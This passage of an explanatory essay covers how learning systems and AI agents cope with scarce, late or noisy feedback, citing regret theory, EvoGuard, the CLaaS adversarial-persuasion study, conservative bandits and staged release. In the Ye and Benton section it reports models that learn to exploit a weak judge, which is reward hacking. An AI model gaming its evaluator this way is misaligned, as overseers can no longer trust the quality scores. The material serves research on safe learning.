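As before, the first report makes B look better than A, and the agent needs two more reports to correct this. It chooses B ten times before each of those two, so it earns 0.2 for 21 episodes instead of 3. Its degradation is still −75%, but its total loss compared with always choosing A rises from 1.8 to 12.6.

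Late feedback does less harm than missing feedback in this example. If the outcomes of episodes 2 to 11 all arrived together after episode 11, the agent would return to A at once. Missing feedback can also postpone the dip. If the agent had received no report on the first, exploratory episode, it would have kept its low estimate of B and gone back to A.

### Small differences and all-or-nothing rewards

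In the example, every report on B was the same. In practice, outcomes vary by chance, and it takes many of them to tell a slightly better version of a system from a slightly worse one. For success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives

trials per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from 92% takes about 3,200 trials of each version, but only about 430 if the second rate is 95%.

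If the developer learns the outcome of only one use in ten, collecting 3,200 outcomes takes 32,000 uses. Wrong reports also increase the number of reports needed. If a random 5% of reports record a success as a failure or a failure as a success, the developer needs about 5,500 reports per version.

A reward for completing a whole task causes a different problem, because an agent may never earn it. Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ tries, or about a million. At one try a minute, the first success would take about two years on average. If someone marked each choice right or wrong, the agent could correct all its mistakes on the second try.

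Offline training makes success much more frequent. An agent that gets each choice right 90% of the time completes the task about once in eight tries. But if a distribution shift lowers that rate to 70%, the agent succeeds only once in about 1,250 tries. The shift then also removes most of the rewards the agent needs to adapt to it.

### Regret with full and partial feedback

Learning theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define as

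regret = total reward of the best single option − total reward the agent earned

Some learning methods have a proven upper bound on regret. Suppose an agent chooses one of K = 100 options in each of n = 10,000 rounds, and every loss lies between 0 and 1.

If the agent sees the loss every option would have produced, it can use a method called Hedge. Hedge gives each option a weight and, after each round, multiplies that weight by exp(−η × loss), where η sets the speed of learning. Options that do badly soon have little influence. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on economic forecasting, gives the upper bound for this method shown in the first row of the table.

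Often an agent sees only the result of the option it chose. Researchers call this a bandit problem. A method called Exp3 handles it by estimating the loss of every option in each round. It divides the chosen option's loss by the probability of choosing that option, and records zero for all the others. These estimates are right on average, but they vary a great deal. If an option always has a loss of 0.5 and the agent chooses it 1% of the time, its estimated loss is 50 in about one round out of a hundred and zero in the rest.

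| What the agent sees after each round | Ceiling on regret | Average excess loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| The result of every option | √(n ln K / 2) = 152 | 0.015 |
| The result of its own choice only | √(2nK ln K) = 3,035 | 0.30 |

The agent would need 400 times as many rounds, or four million, to bring the second ceiling down to an average of 0.015. *Online Learning* (2019), an introduction to the subject, attributes a factor of √K, which is 10 here, to seeing only one result. The remaining factor of two comes from the constants in these two bounds.

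An agent's regret may be much lower than its upper limit. But Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also show that every method for the bandit problem has cases in which its regret is at least √(nK) / 20, or 50 in this example. Some regret is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, and this minimum grows with the number of options.

They also cover the case in which the agent gets feedback in only m of the n rounds. The lowest average excess loss that a method can guarantee is then on the order of √(ln K / m) if the feedback covers every option, and √(K / m) if it covers only the chosen one. These bounds depend on m but not on n, so an agent that gets feedback in a tenth of the rounds needs ten times as many rounds to get the same bound as one that gets feedback in every round.

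This result assumes that the agent picks the reported rounds at random. Tenants who complain about the heating are not a random sample, so a controller that relies on complaints could learn incorrectly as well as slowly.

### What low regret leaves open

A ceiling on total regret doesn't limit the depth of a dip. A regret of 152 could come from complete failure in 152 consecutive rounds, followed by perfect choices. The bandit ceiling would allow more than 3,000 consecutive rounds of complete failure.

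Low regret also means little if no single option does well overall. Suppose one option is always right before a distribution shift and always wrong after it, and another is the reverse. If the shift comes halfway through, the best single option is right half of the time, so an agent can have zero regret while being wrong half of the time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi recommend comparing the agent with the best sequence of options that switches a limited number of times. The upper bound on this regret is higher and rises with the number of switches.

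Regret is also hard to interpret when an agent's choices change what happens next, as with the lender whose applicants all began to wear Oxford shoes. It is usually measured against what another option would have earned from the same applicants. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) introduces policy regret, which compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by following an alternative from the start, including how others would have responded. The paper proves that no bandit method can guarantee low average policy regret in general, though a guarantee becomes possible if the responses depend only on a limited number of recent choices. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same measure for agents that face an adapting opponent.

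### Language agents that rewrite their own instructions

A language agent is a language model that carries out tasks by giving commands or using tools. Some learn during use by saving notes and reading them before later tasks. Because their weights don't change, they avoid catastrophic forgetting, but a misleading note can still make them worse.

*EVOGUARD* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep a document of instructions, called a skill, for each type of task. After every task, a model rewrites the skill based on that single attempt. The researchers collected 1,137 rewrites for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and tested them on separate tasks. Of these rewrites, 42.2% lowered the success rate, 50.0% raised it and the rest left it unchanged. A model trained to write skills did little better, with 40.0% of its rewrites lowering the success rate.

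These figures probably overstate how often a rewrite lowers success. Each test used a limited number of tasks, so a rewrite with no effect could easily score a little lower by chance. Only 7.7% of the rewrites lowered success by 10 points or more, and 11.3% raised it by that much.

The more useful evidence comes from agents that worked through a stream of tasks while their skills changed:

| Tasks | No skills | Every rewrite accepted | Rewrites selected by EvoGuard |
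|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, two smaller models | 36.7% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| ALFWorld, a larger model | 54.9% | 57.4% | 69.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) | 10.2% | 9.4% | 15.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.1% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

Learning from single attempts was therefore worthwhile on the household tasks, even without any check. It had no clear benefit on the other two sets, but the losses there are too small to mean much. The loss on LiveCodeBench was less than one problem out of 175.

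The averages hide some severe losses. On household tasks that involved heating an object, in rooms outside the training set, the larger model succeeded 50.7% of the time without skills and 15.9% when it accepted every rewrite. EvoGuard's selection raised this only to 33.3%. The results are also averages over the whole stream, so they can't show whether success dipped at first and then recovered.

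EvoGuard collects feedback in advance to make up for the lack of it during use. The researchers scored a large pool of skills on private test tasks, then trained a small model to read two skills and pick the better one. In use, the model compares each rewrite with the current skill and needs no further trials. It accepted only about 43% of the rewrites. The same model without this training did no better than accepting every rewrite, so the benefit came from the scored examples. The trained model may be less reliable if a shift makes the agent's new work unlike the private test tasks.

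### Verdicts, corrections and written feedback

An agent that is told only that its attempt failed learns little about what would have worked. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much more an agent learns from a full correction than from a verdict alone. Their agents handled 97 simulated customer requests at a bank, which required finding the right rules among about 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted every request four times and could save short rules between attempts. After a failure, an agent that got only a verdict could record what to avoid, while one that got a correction also saw the right sequence of actions.

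The table shows the results for the model Mistral Large. The third column counts the requests that the agent without memory never solved.

| Feedback after each attempt | Success over all attempts | Newly solved, out of 84 | Chance of repeating a success on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | – | – |
| Right or wrong | 10.3% | 5 | 88% |
| Right or wrong, with a correction after failure | 17.0% | 22 | 65% |

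Corrections led to many more new solutions, but the solutions were less consistent, perhaps because the extra requests were harder. The learning agents started at about the same level as the agent without memory, with no large early dip. With corrections, the number of successes went from 9 on the first attempt to 18, 16 and 23 on later attempts. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 24.8% without memory and 39.7% with corrections.

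The study is a favourable test in several ways. Its feedback was always correct and arrived after every attempt, but Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong. The agents also met the same requests repeatedly, so the results don't measure how well the rules carry over to new kinds of request. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

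Written feedback also helped a model whose weights changed during use. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the small model Qwen3-8B could follow a set of rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker changed its approach as the defender improved, so the shift was continuous. The defender learned from 100 scenarios and saw each only once.

| How the model learned | Final success rate |
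|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% |
| Examples added to its prompt | 24.1% |
| Weight updates from a numerical reward (two methods) | 43.9% and 49.0% |
| Weight updates from written feedback | 75.2% |

The written feedback came with a different training method, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of richer information. Reusing old attempts helped the model learn more from scarce feedback, but only up to a point. With one of the reward-based methods, training collapsed when the model could reuse an attempt for up to 50 updates instead of 25, because the old attempts came from a policy too different from the current one.

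Another way to stretch scarce feedback is to train a second model to imitate the expert who provides it, but this can also cause performance to decline. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models to write short stories and research plans, with a stronger model standing in for the human expert. When they used a weaker model as the judge, the expert's scores rose at first but started to fall within a few hundred training steps, because the trained models had learned to produce what the judge scored highly.

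They therefore collected fresh feedback from the expert and retrained the judge at intervals. For the stories, this achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert samples than direct training, and all of the improvement with three times fewer. Judges trained only on the expert's scores were much easier to exploit than those trained on its full written reasoning. In a version that used fewer resources by changing only the judge's prompt, most of the expert feedback was used to choose prompts and check whether quality had begun to fall. A developer with little expert feedback may thus need to use much of it to detect a dip.

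### The low-stakes argument

How much a dip matters depends on how much harm the mistakes do. In *low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a setting in which no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. This period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system may do badly for a while after a distribution shift, but retraining on the new cases eventually adapts it, and the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm in total.

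The formal version compares the system with an ideal one. Let U_t(y) be the expected final outcome if the system gives answer y at step t and ideal answers at every later step.

1. After the system's actual answer at step t, an ideal answer at step t + 1 leaves the expected outcome unchanged. So U_{t+1}(ideal answer) = U_t(actual answer).
2. The total shortfall is therefore the sum, over all steps, of U_t(ideal answer) − U_t(actual answer).
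3. This sum has the same form as regret, so theorems about online learning can put a ceiling on it.

The ceiling Christiano aims for is proportional to

ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k is the delay before the system can learn from a decision, measured in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. The average shortfall is then proportional to ρk / √T. It shrinks with time, but a tenfold increase in the delay has to be offset by a hundredfold increase in the number of decisions. Late feedback therefore narrows the range of situations that count as low-stakes.

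Theorems of this kind hold for convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano expects a similar result for them and says that experiments he knows of broadly agree. The kitchen robot experiments by Zhou and colleagues give a reason for caution, because two of the training methods never recovered from their dip. However, those agents learned from biased value estimates, whereas the argument assumes a training signal that is right on average.

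Accurate feedback is a demanding assumption, and retraining can only correct errors that show up in the feedback. Christiano notes that a world that changes only in small steps could still deteriorate if people don't understand what AI systems are doing.

He presents the low-stakes setting as a simpler problem to solve first and does not claim it describes the world. The setting mainly excludes mistakes that do irreversible harm before anyone can retrain the system.

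### Mistakes that retraining cannot undo

A system can have a tiny average error and still be likely to cause a catastrophe. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 decisions is 63%. Retraining can't prevent a catastrophe if that catastrophe is the first example to learn from. When a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus, usually nobody is hurt, but an update after a fatal collision would not undo the death.

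Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the usual regret guarantees assume agents can recover from every mistake. Under a ceiling of √T errors in T decisions, for example, a system could make 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in a million. Its error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1% while the number of errors rose tenfold. If each error is a catastrophe, the total number of errors has to approach zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether by multiplying the chances of avoiding it at each step.

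An agent can't learn by trial and error which untried actions are disastrous, and letting it ask a mentor what to do provably doesn't solve this in general. In the worst case, the agent either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

If the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a family simple enough to learn online, an agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. The basic idea, described in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), is that the agent acts by itself when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help.

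This guarantee assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. For a system that uses the wrong features, a stopped school bus may look much like a stopped city bus, although drivers may pass only the city bus. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it doesn't cover the mentor's mistakes. In the Austin case in January 2026, the robotaxi asked for help, and the remote assistant gave it the wrong answer.

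### Staying close to the old policy

For mistakes that cost money or comfort and cause no lasting harm, a developer can set a limit on the total loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants an algorithm to improve its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They require that, after every round,

reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × reward the default option would have earned so far

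with α = 0.1 in this case. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the agent's budget for exploring. Each round of the default option adds to the budget, and a bad experiment uses it up. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the option with the highest plausible value, given the results so far.
2. It makes a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be after choosing that option.
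3. If this estimate is not negative, it chooses the option. Otherwise it falls back to the default.

In the example with actions A and B, A is the default and adds 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, to the budget each time. Because B might earn nothing, trying it could use up 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, so the agent must choose A nine times for each time it tries B. With reports on only one in ten of B's outcomes, the agent still has to choose B 21 times to find out that A is better, but the budget spreads those choices over about 210 episodes instead of 21. The total loss is still 12.6, but the dip is shallower and about ten times as long.

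Wu and colleagues proved that the price of this safety is an extra regret roughly proportional to

K / (α × μ₀)

where K is the number of alternatives and μ₀ is the average reward of the default. Halving the permitted loss doubles this extra cost. No algorithm can avoid it entirely in the worst case, but it hardly grows with time, so it matters less and less per round. If the rewards don't follow a fixed distribution, the extra cost of their method rises with the square of 1/α, so halving the permitted loss quadruples it.

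The limit applies to the total since the beginning, not to current performance. After 1,000 episodes of A, the agent has a budget of 80, so it can earn nothing for 111 episodes in a row without breaking the rule. A hospital would not accept a week without heat just because its heating had worked well for years, so it would also need a limit on each day's performance.

According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it is impossible to satisfy a stricter rule that the agent must never earn less reward than the old policy would have. Many guarantees therefore concern expected reward and hold only with high probability. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) covers the reward the agent actually earns, but assumes that the default option always gives the same known reward.

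Falling back to the old policy also slows learning, because its results may provide little information about the alternatives, as *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes. The same is true of the experience gathered in a warm-up. And if a distribution shift has made the old policy fail, keeping performance within 10% of its level is no protection.

### Releasing a new version in stages

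Many developers limit the damage from a new version by giving it to a small share of users first. Automatic Jump-Start did something similar within each episode when it let the new policy control only the last few steps. The disadvantage is that a smaller share produces evidence more slowly. The table applies the earlier test of 90% against 92% success to a service with 1,000 uses a day:

| Share of uses for the new version | Trials of the new version | Days needed | Largest possible fall in overall success |
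|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,200 | 6 | 45 points |
| 10% | 1,640 | 16 | 9 points |
| 1% | 1,460 | 146 | 0.9 points |

The last column shows what would happen if the new version always failed. If the developer learns the outcome of only one use in ten, every test takes ten times as long, and the most cautious test would last four years. Wu and colleagues note that developers can stop such a test early, but they may then miss an improvement.

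Staged release works best for frequent failures, which show up after a few uses, but is much weaker against rare ones. If the new version causes no accidents in 1,640 trials, its true accident rate could still be as high as one in 550, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without an accident, which would take ten months if the new version had a 10% share of use.
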